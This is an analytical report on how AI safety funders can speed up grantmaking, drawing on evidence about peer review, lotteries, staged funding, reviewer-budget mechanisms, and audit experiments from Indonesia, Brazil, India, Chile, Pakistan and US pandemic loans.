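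Uncertain funding can also make a careful funder handle grants badly. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund didn't know how much money it would have, so it put on hold about the weakest 40% of the grants that met its funding standard. Some applicants waited months without hearing why.

### How exposed is the new money to AI share prices?

Part of the lesson from FTX applies to today's donors. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, staff and Public Benefit Fund look like separate donors, but a slump in AI shares would make nearly all of them poorer at once. Their situation differs from FTX's because Anthropic and OpenAI sell products to real customers, and a fall in the companies' value wouldn't let anyone reclaim gifts that donors had made honestly.

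Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors bought them despite fears of an AI bubble (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the shares were offered at $83, opened above $111 and soon fell to about $97. He puts the company's 2025 loss at $42 billion.

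Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion, so the drop from $111 to $97 reduced it by about $19 billion. The founders couldn't have sold at the peak, so the loss was on paper. The danger is that charities hire staff based on paper gains.

When a funder promises a grant, it can protect the grantee by selling enough shares to cover the full amount. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion in AI shares and commits $100 million a year for five years. If it keeps the shares and they lose 70% of their value before the first payment, it has $300 million left and can pay for only three years. If it sells $500 million of shares at the start, it can pay for all five years whatever happens to the price. It gives up the gains on those shares if the price rises, but that loss is modest compared with the harm of abandoning research groups halfway.

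Older donors have faced this too. Tallinn has cited crypto prices and a shortage of cash as limits on his giving, and Moskovitz's wealth still depends partly on Meta, which is spending heavily on AI.

How much harm a slump would do depends on its cause. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, safety work would be less urgent, and researchers leaving AI companies might be cheaper to hire. If they fell because of competition between companies or rising costs, models would keep improving while funding to test them shrank.

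Donors who expect share prices to fall might hurry their grants, but they only need to sell the shares quickly. They can move the shares into a donor-advised fund, have the fund sell them, and take another year to decide who should get the money.

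## Which ways of reviewing applications hold up at speed?

A funder that wants to review faster needs to know what review adds. The best data come from NIH, where expert panels score applications and the institutes fund them roughly in order of score until the money runs out. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 R01 grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the papers, citations and patents that followed. According to Nintil, a blog that has surveyed the research on grant review, this is by far the largest sample.

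NIH converts review scores into percentiles, where lower is better. Li and Agha found that grants rated ten points worse led to about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents, after adjusting for the scientists' publications, past grants and universities. The panels were therefore doing more than rewarding famous applicants. Without the adjustment, the gap in citations was about 20%.

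Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the sample included many grants with scores too weak to be funded today. They kept the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, the range in which NIH now makes its close decisions. Within that range, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58% of those that turned out to be in the more cited half, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

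Both findings can be right. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score ten percentile points better went with about 96 more citations, against an average of 291 per grant. But grants with the same score varied so much that nobody could predict a single grant's citations from its score. Part of the 96 also reflects timing, because papers collected about twice as many citations in 2004 as in 1980, and applicants needed increasingly good scores to win over the same period. Li and Agha adjusted for the year and found 1.6% more citations per point. If that holds within the top fifth of proposals, funding the better-scored half of them would produce about 8% more citations than choosing half by lottery.

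Scores are less informative among the best applications because those applications are more alike. In the earlier model of review, a correlation of 0.5 between scores and true quality among all applicants falls to about 0.26 among the top fifth. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a lower correlation, about 0.1, but the true figure is probably higher because citations are a noisy measure of a project's value.

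*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones but can't rank those in between. It also suggests that the top 2% may stand out because well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations, though Li and Agha's adjustments make this unlikely to be the only reason.

Choosing different reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders to see whether reviewers' experience, expertise or similarity to each other explained how far they disagreed. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed a little less, but most effects were small.

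### Where a funder can save time

Reviewers are good at rejecting flawed proposals and fairly good at spotting the very best, so a funder can decide those cases quickly. The FTX Future Fund found the same, with most of its effort going into borderline applications. Spending more panel time on borderline cases seems to improve decisions little. Mistakes there also do less harm on average, because when a funder can't tell two proposals apart, either choice has the same expected value.

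Some proposals that reviewers rate about the same will turn out far better than others, but reviewers can't tell which from the proposals. A funder with an extra week would do better to get new information, by asking for early results or calling a former colleague of the applicant, than to have a third person read the same proposal.

The NIH evidence has two limits for AI safety funders. NIH's reviewers are specialists who spend hours on a proposal, so their success at sorting sound proposals from flawed ones doesn't show that someone could do it in ten minutes. Citation counts also don't measure harm, which a policy campaign can cause if it backfires, so even an application that looks like a clear yes needs a check for that risk.

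### Decisions within days

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants to pay for research on Covid-19. Scientists could fill in the application in under half an hour, and the first winners heard back within 48 hours. Later rounds took about two weeks. The programme gave more than $50 million to some 260 projects.

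The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed its recipients. About 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. This is striking, since most of them worked at leading universities, which one would expect to have money for pandemic research. But recipients have reason to speak well of a funder, and the survey didn't cover the applicants Fast Grants refused. The answers are decent evidence that the money arrived when no other funding did, but they can't show that the projects were as good as those a slower panel would have chosen.

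Fast Grants also had an easier job than most funders. Its applicants already had labs, salaries and publication records, so reviewers could check them quickly, and universities handled the accounts. A funder considering a new group with no office or track record can't rely on checks that others have already done.

Short applications save applicants' time, a benefit that is easy to overlook. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that pays for one year of work and attracts 300 applicants who each spend a day applying. Together they lose more research time than the fellowship funds. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, did much better by this measure. It asked applicants to spend one to two hours, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. About 600 requests arrived, so at two hours each the applicants spent about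 150 working days in total, and the programme recommended $9.62 million in grants.

A funder reviewing applications quickly should reject those it can't judge. The blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications for its 2025 grants and funded 42. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, the blog turned down some great ideas because it couldn't look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Rejecting such applications loses good projects, but it keeps rushed reviews from lowering the standard for funding. A funder that had to spend a set amount by a certain date would find this policy much harder to follow.

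### Drawing lots among close proposals

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder could stop asking them to. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% and that the agency then pick among them at random or based on its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already choosing its Explorer Grants by lottery. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began a trial with its small research grants in which reviewers decide which applications are good enough and the Academy draws lots among those.

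The Academy has since reported more applications and winners from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. Panels may previously have been breaking ties in favour of people like themselves, but the lottery may also have encouraged people to apply who had assumed they would lose. These results don't show whether the research is better or worse, and the grants are too small and varied for anyone to tell quickly.

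A lottery saves less time than it seems to, because applicants still have to write applications and reviewers still have to read them all to decide which ones qualify. It does remove the long final meeting about the close calls. If the estimate from Li and Agha's data is right, a lottery reduces the average value by about 8%, a loss a funder might accept to guard against favouritism. That protection would matter more in AI safety, where reviewers and applicants often know each other, than in a larger field where most are strangers.

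Lotteries suit small grants of similar size. A funder should not use one to award a $70 million grant, because it has time to find out more about a handful of large applicants, and because one unlucky draw could decide a whole year's results. For the same reason, someone should check any project that might do harm before it enters the draw.

Lotteries also help a funder measure what its grants achieve. Applicants who lose a draw are, on average, as good as those who win, so the funder can follow both groups and compare them. AI safety funders have almost no comparisons of this kind. A funder could hold a lottery among its borderline applications each year and ask everyone who entered what they had done two years later. It would learn more from this than from progress reports, and would lose little by choosing at random, since it had already judged the applications to be close.

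### Paying in stages

Staged funding lets a funder decide quickly about a small sum and slowly about a large one. Suppose ten teams each want $10 million and only three will do good work, but reviewers can't tell which. Funding all ten costs $100 million, or about $33 million per success. If the funder instead gives each team $1 million first, watches for six months, and judges correctly four times out of five, it keeps on average 2.4 of the good teams and 1.4 of the bad ones. It then spends about $44 million, or $18 million per success. It also drops an average of 0.6 good teams, which matters if good teams are rare.

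The strongest evidence comes from grants to small firms. In 2017 Sabrina Howell published a study of a US Department of Energy programme that gives firms about $150,000 to test an idea and later lets the winners compete for about $1 million. Officials rank the applicants, so Howell could compare firms just above and just below the cut-off. The first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and also increased its patents and revenue. Howell attributed this to the prototypes the grant paid for, and doubted that investors were just following the government's judgement. The second grant did little, partly because many of the most promising firms had found private money and didn't apply.

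That last result may not apply to AI safety. A promising energy firm can leave a government programme for private investors, but few private investors will pay for research on AI alignment, so the second stage would probably attract strong teams as well as weak ones. Howell's first finding is more useful. A small grant that lets a team build something can greatly help both the team and whoever decides on the next grant.

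The funder also has to act on what it learns. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors meet project teams regularly and can change a project's milestones, budget or end date, or stop it. This oversight takes a lot of time, and a funder short of staff will be tempted to pay the second stage automatically, which only splits one grant into two payments.

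The Laude Institute, which a venture capitalist founded, is trying a faster version. Its Moonshots programme gives eight teams $250,000 each to develop their projects for six months, then has them compete for $10 million over several years. It therefore spends $2 million deciding where to put the $10 million. The US National Science Foundation has contributed $17.25 million. Bak-Coleman dislikes the programme, which he compares to a startup accelerator with a "Demo Day", and thinks the eligible topics favour industry. His comparison points to a real weakness, which the EU's milestone payments share: teams that must give a demonstration after six months will pick work that looks good by then.

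By contrast, the conditional $52 million in Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution depends on hiring and computing needs, not on the quality of the research. This staging protects Coefficient from paying for unfilled positions and unused computers, which is a serious risk with a new group that plans to grow fast. Coefficient could still end up funding a full team that spends years on a bad idea.

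Still, tying the money to research results could have been worse. Resolution says it wants either to make progress towards more reliable alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. If the last $52 million depended on progress, the team would have a reason to play down evidence of the difficulties. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several funders once it has shown success, so the main test of its research will come when it asks for that money. For now Coefficient is its only funder, and nobody else has a stake in checking the work.

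### A short look, then a long one

In a two-stage call, every applicant gets a quick review and only a shortlist gets a thorough one. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project ran its first round this way. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged all of them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team and how usable the results would be, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

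| Step | Applications left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First applications | 800+ | |
| Shortlist | 101 | about 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

The quick first stage rejected seven out of eight applicants, while the slow stage rejected only two in five of those who remained. That is a strange way to use expert reviewers, since the people with the least information make the largest cut.

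The table uses the earlier model for a rough comparison of four ways to choose 60 projects from 800 applications. It assumes that a quick look takes one hour and has an r of 0.3, and that a careful review takes ten hours and has an r of 0.5. Quality is given in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Method | Hours of review | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look only | 800 | 0.57 |
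| Quick look, shortlist of 101 | 1,810 | 0.79 |
| Quick look, shortlist of 200 | 2,800 | 0.93 |
| Careful review for all | 8,000 | 0.94 |

With a shortlist of 101 applications, the funder gets 84% of the quality of a full review for less than a quarter of the work. With 200, it gets almost all of the quality for about a third of the work. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions and on errors in the two stages being independent, which they won't be if the same people do both. But a funder that already has experts lined up should probably send them more applications than it does.

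Helping applicants with their plans probably makes the winning projects better, and a shortlisted team that loses still ends up with a better proposal. The help also makes the second stage harder to judge, because a polished plan may owe a lot to the institute's staff. The institute hasn't released the scores or the reasons for its choices, and the projects are too new to have results.

A two-stage call can still be slow. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and named its winners in the first half of 2026. Some of that time went to helping shortlisted applicants, and a government body has to follow procurement and legal rules that a private donor doesn't. Donors who joined during the round added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

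### Reviewers with separate budgets

Panels usually average their members' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that this puts novel ideas at a disadvantage, because reviewers seldom agree about them. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's programme directors, who were free to ignore the average, preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one was enthusiastic.

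The S-process, short for "Simulation Process", goes further and gives each reviewer separate control over some of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed it to advise Jaan Tallinn, and it works like this:

1. Each reviewer draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $200,000 might save a group from closing, and the next $200,000 might do half as much good.
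2. The reviewers discuss their disagreements, vote on which ones to talk about, and change their curves if they change their minds.
3. The donor draws similar curves for the reviewers, showing how much the next dollar is worth in each reviewer's hands.
4. Software shares out the donor's money among the reviewers according to those curves. It then spends each reviewer's share on whichever application that reviewer values most at that point, until the money is gone.
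5. The donor looks at the result and can make final changes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how much the choice of reviewers matters. Twelve reviewers took part in 2025, with six in a main group, three in a group focused on fairness and three in a group focused on freedom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, got $1,607,000, of which the freedom reviewers recommended $1,561,000 and the main reviewers $46,000. A panel that averaged its scores would probably have given the institute much less.

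The donor can also move money towards the reviewers whose judgement seems best. The fund had expected the freedom group to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the final figure was $13.99 million. The method protects unusual projects from a veto, but it also lets a single enthusiastic reviewer fund a bad one, and among a dozen reviewers, at least one is likely to be too enthusiastic about something. The method also works only if the reviewers differ from one another.

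### Checking fast grants against slow ones

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants provide some of the only data on whether quick decisions in AI safety match slow ones. Individual grantors give money to an applicant straight away, and reviewers later decide how much the applicant should get in total, including the early grant.

In 2025, about $7.7 million in fast grants went to groups that the reviewers later recommended. Seven of those groups had received more than the reviewers recommended, by $590,000 in total. So about 92% of that $7.7 million went where the slower review would have sent it. The largest mismatch was the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 when the reviewers recommended $85,000.

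This is encouraging, but it makes the fast grantors look a little too good. The published list leaves out groups that got a fast grant and no recommendation, and the reviewers knew which groups had already won support. Agreement between the grantors and the reviewers also doesn't prove that either was right, since they come from the same small field. Even so, any funder with a fast track could easily run a similar test by putting a sample of its fast grants through the slow process and counting the disagreements.

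### Opening the process to more donors

Lightcone Commons opened the same method to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that each donor ranks projects, reviewers or both in order of preference. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the first pays $25,000 and the second $75,000. The second then pays the last $50,000 alone. The first donor's remaining $75,000 goes to the next project on that donor's list.

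Charitable giving slows down when each donor waits for the others to pay first, to keep more money for projects that only that donor cares about. With a fixed rule for sharing costs, nobody gains much by waiting.

The platform's first round closed to applications on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to add about $5 million. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the round is now finished and its grants are public. The grants are only weeks old. They show whom the donors trusted, but it will take a year or two to see how well those people chose.

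Habryka wants to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait from about two months to two or three weeks. Donors can also let chosen people make grants at once, and the next round reimburses a grant if it decides to fund the same project. Habryka encourages donors to give bigger budgets to people whose fast grants later score well, which rewards them for predicting a more careful judgement and discourages carelessness.

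How well application review works depends on how much time the reviewers have. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who has reviewed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, describes its 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026). Even after the first filter, reviewers had more than 200 applications, and the fund expected each reviewer to spend about 30 hours, or at most about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than expected, sometimes several times more in past rounds, and still felt that the process "was clearly breaking down".

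Lightcone Commons lets its reviewers ignore applications outside their fields, which should give them more time for the ones they understand. But an unusual project may fall outside everyone's field, and then nobody reviews it properly.

### Paying reviewers a share of the money

Reviewers on Lightcone Commons get 2% of the money that donors allocate through them. A reviewer whose choices direct $5 million earns $100,000, which is a lot for a few weeks of nonprofit work. The fee could attract people who wouldn't take a full-time grantmaking job.

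Reviewers earn the same 2% whichever group gets the money, so the fee doesn't push them towards any particular project. It distorts the donor's earlier decisions about how much to give and whom to trust. Suppose a reviewer directing $5 million thinks that only half of it would go to good projects this quarter and that the donor should save the rest. Saying so would cost the reviewer $50,000. Even if every reviewer is honest, naturally enthusiastic ones will earn more and stay, and sceptical ones may drift away.

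Reviewers also have a reason to please donors. If donors give more money to reviewers who share their views, those reviewers will have the largest budgets, even if others have better judgement. Donors who want an independent second opinion might therefore not get one.

Donors can see the reviews and other reviewers criticize them, which limits the damage. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system only in ways that others would notice. But a bias towards giving more is hard to see in any single review, because each one may look sensible.

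Lightcone Commons could pay reviewers for the amount that donors ask them to consider, whether or not they recommend spending it. This could keep most of the benefit and remove most of the distortion. Lightcone Commons could also hold back part of the fee for two years and pay it only to reviewers whose recommended projects did well, but someone would have to judge the results, which almost nobody in the field does systematically yet.

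### How the designs compare

| Design | Time to decision | What it protects against | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast grants | Two days to two weeks at Fast Grants | Delay, and long applications | Weak: a survey of winners |
| Lottery among close proposals | About as long as a normal panel, less the final ranking | Favouritism in close calls | Good that panels can't rank close proposals; little on the value of the projects lotteries pick |
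| Staged funding | Quick for the first payment, months for the next | Paying in full for a project that stalls | Fairly strong for small first grants to firms; untested in AI safety |
| Two-stage call | Several months or more at the Alignment Project | Reviewers with too many applications | Weak: no results from projects yet |
| Separate budgets | About two months at Lightcone Commons | A veto by the majority | Weak: shows who got money, not what they achieved |
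| Fast grants with a later check | Days to weeks | Waiting for the next round | Modest: 92% agreement with slower review in 2025, with some cases missing |

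## Which audits have reduced waste?

A funder can safely decide faster if someone checks the grants afterwards and the people spending the money know the check is coming. The clearest evidence comes from village roads in Indonesia. A national programme gave each village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and many villages used it to cover dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. Villagers elected a team to buy the materials and pay the workers. Corrupt teams could bill for rocks that never arrived, or for work that their neighbours had done for free.

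In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 villages that were about to build a road. He randomly chose 283, where his staff announced before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect the project. The other villages had the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

After the villages finished their roads, engineers dug ten sample holes in each one to estimate how much material it contained. They asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and built four short test roads to measure how much sand and gravel is normally lost during construction. Olken then compared his estimate of each road's cost with the cost the village had reported. About 27.7% of the money was missing in villages that didn't expect an audit, and 19.2% in villages that did.

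Most of the reduction must have come from fear of the audit, because auditors had visited only about one in four of these villages when the engineers took their measurements. Almost a fifth of the money still went missing where an audit was certain. The auditors found some violation in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were faults in the paperwork, and they hardly ever had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Teams that expected an audit also gave more jobs to officials' relatives, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms the auditors weren't checking.

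Each audit cost $335 and reduced the missing money by $468. Olken suspected that a lower chance of an audit might be better value. If the agency audited one village in four, the cost would fall to about $84 per village, and the savings would cover it even if they were only a fifth as large.

Olken also tried having villagers do the checking. In some villages his staff sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the project team accounted for the money, and in others they added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the amount of missing money hardly changed on average. The invitations reduced overbilling for wages, which workers had a personal reason to notice, but not for materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the same experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that the villagers' efforts helped where no audit was coming, but not where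 one was. People may leave the checking to professionals when they know an audit is coming.

### Audits by lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing a small random share of the country's towns, drawing the names in public alongside the national lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for a week or two. They inspected a random selection of projects that used federal money, then published a report online and sent it to the police, prosecutors and the town council. By February 2015 the lotteries had selected 1,949 towns.

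In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared towns that the lottery had picked before with towns that it was picking for the first time. The towns with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, and this difference should be due to the audit because only chance separated the two groups. An audit also made a town 20% more likely to later face a police crackdown or see its mayor convicted. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in corruption to mayors' fear of such consequences.

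In towns with an AM radio station, each additional neighbouring town audited cut corruption by 7.5%, but there was no such effect in towns without local media. A town had only about a 1.3% chance of being audited in each lottery, which added up to between 9% and 26% over a mayor's term, depending on the state. So even a fairly small risk of an audit seems to change behaviour if people hear about it.

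But the audits didn't reduce mismanagement, such as badly kept records or badly stored medicine. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim looked at officials in the same programme and found only one short-run improvement, in management practices in very corrupt towns. This is discouraging for grantmaking, where the main worry is honest people paying for work that achieves little.

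### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors sold reports for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly put the plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones.

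Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues moved a random half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a common pool, high enough to pay for real measurements.
- Technicians repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

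Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest. The plants responded by polluting less. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

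Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But it does show how much can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. AI evaluators also have this problem when they take money from the companies whose models they test.

### How checking can make things worse

Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an open auction or sign a contract directly with a supplier. The government had been urging them to use auctions, which are more transparent. But an auction has more steps, and the national audit office's protocol included 53 possible checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts.

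Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared otherwise similar public bodies just above and just below the importance-score cut-offs that the audit office uses to decide whom to audit more often. Bodies just above a cut-off were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. Afterwards, the share of their spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and direct contracts made up the difference. Officials justified more than half of the shift by citing an emergency. More of the contracts went to firms that had sold to the same body before.

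The effect halved in the second year, possibly because officials elsewhere had heard about the protocol by then. Officials had learned that an open process gave auditors more mistakes to find. Grantmakers would learn something similar if auditors mainly looked for gaps in the file, because a first grant to an unknown researcher with an odd idea usually leaves a messier record than a renewal for a well-known group.

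Checks before payment have drawbacks too. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought everyday goods such as paper and cleaning products. The officials paid anything from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020). Before they could pay a supplier, a separate audit office had to approve the paperwork, and it could hold up the payment by asking for more documents. The officials were more likely to see incomplete paperwork than overpaying as a serious threat to their careers.

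Bandiera and colleagues gave some of the officials about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval. For other purchases, they gave the audit office a fixed list of the documents it could ask for. Prices fell by 9% on average for goods of the same quality. Where the audit office tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, prices fell by up to 20%. Where it approved purchases promptly, the extra freedom made no difference.

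Auditors still checked the cash purchases after the year ended, so the experiment supports moving some checks from before payment to after it, not abolishing them. The experiment also involved goods whose prices are easy to compare. Overpaying for a pen is easier to identify than making a wasteful grant, which a grantmaker can defend as a risky bet that failed.

### The Recovery Act and the pandemic loans

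The US government had to pay out enormous sums quickly in 2009 and again in 2020, and it checked the spending very differently each time.

The $787 billion Recovery Act funded the research grants that gave NIH its temporary windfall. A board of 12 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, monitored the spending as it happened, and recipients of contracts, grants and loans had to report publicly how they used the money. The Recovery Board's *2010 Annual Report* (2010) put more weight on preventing fraud than on prosecuting it. The board's chairman, Earl Devaney, later said that attention from citizens, politicians and the media had deterred fraud, according to Nextgov's *Transparency credited for preventing Recovery Act fraud* (2012).

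In 2020 the Small Business Administration (SBA) made payments before checking them. By 2022 it had provided more than $1 trillion in loans, guarantees and grants to over 10 million firms, mostly through two programmes. In the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), banks made loans that the government guaranteed and would forgive if the business met certain conditions. In a disaster loan programme, the SBA lent directly. Borrowers could certify their own applications as accurate. Staff of the House Committee on Small Business later concluded that the SBA had taken shortcuts in the hope of recovering bad payments.

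GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) describes the checks that the SBA eventually built. Software compared applications with government databases and looked for anything unusual, staff read the suspicious files, and the SBA referred likely fraud to its inspector general. By the time the whole process was running, the SBA had already paid out 55% of the disaster loan money and approved 66% of the PPP money. The SBA then overwhelmed its inspector general with almost 3 million referrals about disaster loans, about 2 million of which were duplicates, contained errors or had too little information to investigate.

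Official estimates of fraud in the two emergencies differ widely. A White House (2010) report gave one figure for the Recovery Act, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes another from Devaney, who said fraud usually takes 5 to 7% of large government outlays.

| Money | Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery Act | Under 0.2% of reported awards | White House, 2010 | Awards under active fraud investigation |
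| Recovery Act | Under 1% of spending | The board's chairman | Losses to fraud |
| Pandemic loans | $36 billion, about 3% | SBA, 2023 | Likely fraud |
| Pandemic loans | Over $200 billion, about 17% | SBA's inspector general, 2023 | Potentially fraudulent loans |

The table compares awards under investigation, losses and suspicious loans, which are different things, so it doesn't show that fraud was 17 times as common in the pandemic loans. The two estimates for those loans differ more than fivefold even though they cover the same money. Estimates also grow as people keep looking. The inspector general had earlier put the total at about $106 billion, going by the figures in CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans*. Most of the people making the estimates also had a stake in them, since Devaney ran the board and the SBA ran the loans.

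The Recovery Act and the pandemic programmes also paid different kinds of recipients. About two-thirds of the Recovery Act consisted of tax benefits and entitlements, and GAO's *Recovery Act* counts about $219 billion in grants for use in states and localities. Agencies already had ways to pay most of these recipients. Millions of businesses, many of them unknown to the SBA, applied to the pandemic programmes within months.

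Comparing the two pandemic programmes is fairer, because the same inspector general made both estimates. The estimates are about 35% of the disaster loan money and 8% of the PPP money. PPP's banks knew many of their customers and had to follow anti-money-laundering rules, while the SBA approved disaster loans in batches until August 2020. The programmes also had different rules for borrowers, so the checks don't explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that simple checks of who is applying are worth doing before paying out money, even in an emergency.

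Software from the Recovery Act might have helped the SBA, but the board's data tools had disappeared when the board closed in 2015.

### What if there is no road to measure?

Olken's engineers could dig up a road and measure how much rock was in it. An auditor of research grants can check whether a group hired the people it said it would, ran the experiments and released the code. If a grant paid for an AI evaluation, a second team can rerun the test, which is about the closest research equivalent to digging up the road. These checks don't show whether the work was worth funding, so someone has to judge that.

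Counting failed projects wouldn't show whether a funder wasted money, since a failed project may have been a good bet. It would also lead grantmakers to back fewer long shots, just as audited officials in Chile used auctions less. An auditor would need to know what the funder knew and expected when it made the grant, and years later the only way to find out is to read what its staff wrote down.

Few outsiders have evaluated past AI safety grants. In 2021 the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere checked the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that six had gone better than expected, five had gone about as well as expected, three had gone less well than hoped, and three had failed. He found too little information to judge the other six.

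Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 did at least as well as expected. Depending on how the six he couldn't judge turned out, the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. That looks decent for a fund that backed individuals and small projects, but it rests on one person's expectations for each grant.

All of these grants also came before the fund's rapid growth. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with grants from the year to March 2023, though comparing the results would have directly tested whether growth had lowered quality.

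Later reviews have been patchy. In 2022 Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. The method was quick and good at showing where people disagreed, but he recommended slower methods for important decisions.

In 2024 Arb Research, a small consultancy, published an assessment of AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into research teams. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, so they chose their own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. A funder deciding whether to renew the camp's grant would have more reason to trust the figures if it had picked the reviewer itself, though nothing suggests that Arb's estimates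 were too favourable.

Coefficient Giving reviews past grants mainly at renewal, so it probably learns least about grantees that never ask for more money.

### A scheme for sampling grants

The experiments suggest a scheme that an AI safety funder could run fairly cheaply. Nobody has tested the whole combination on research grants, so a funder should treat it as a trial.

1. Before making a grant, the investigator writes down a few predictions with probabilities. For example, there might be an 80% chance that the group hires four researchers within a year, and a 30% chance that another lab uses its method within two.
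2. Each year the funder draws a random sample of grants that are 18 months to three years old. Everyone knows the odds in advance, but nobody knows which grants will come up.
3. The funder assigns reviewers to the sampled grants by lot. They had no part in the original decision, and they receive a flat fee from a pool that several funders share.
4. A second reviewer repeats one review in five without seeing the first verdict.
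5. The funder publishes the results, including the predictions and the grantee's reply. For small grants to individuals, it publishes only totals.

The reviewers should ask the same questions about every grant, whether it went through a fast track or a long investigation. Otherwise staff will start to favour whichever route attracts fewer questions, as staff did in Chile. The questions should include whether the reviewers would have made the grant at that size knowing only what the funder knew then, and whether they would make it now.

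The predictions protect investigators who back long shots, because someone who gave a project a 10% chance of success made no mistake if it failed. But if an investigator's 80% predictions come true only half the time, that investigator is too optimistic, as the World Bank's appraisals became, and the funder can discount their next forecasts.

Investigators could protect themselves by predicting only easy things, as governments did when they chose milestones for EU recovery money. The funder could also ask one standard question about every grant, such as how likely the reviewer is to rank it in the top half of the sample. Only half of the grants can be there, so an investigator who answers 90% every time will soon look overconfident.

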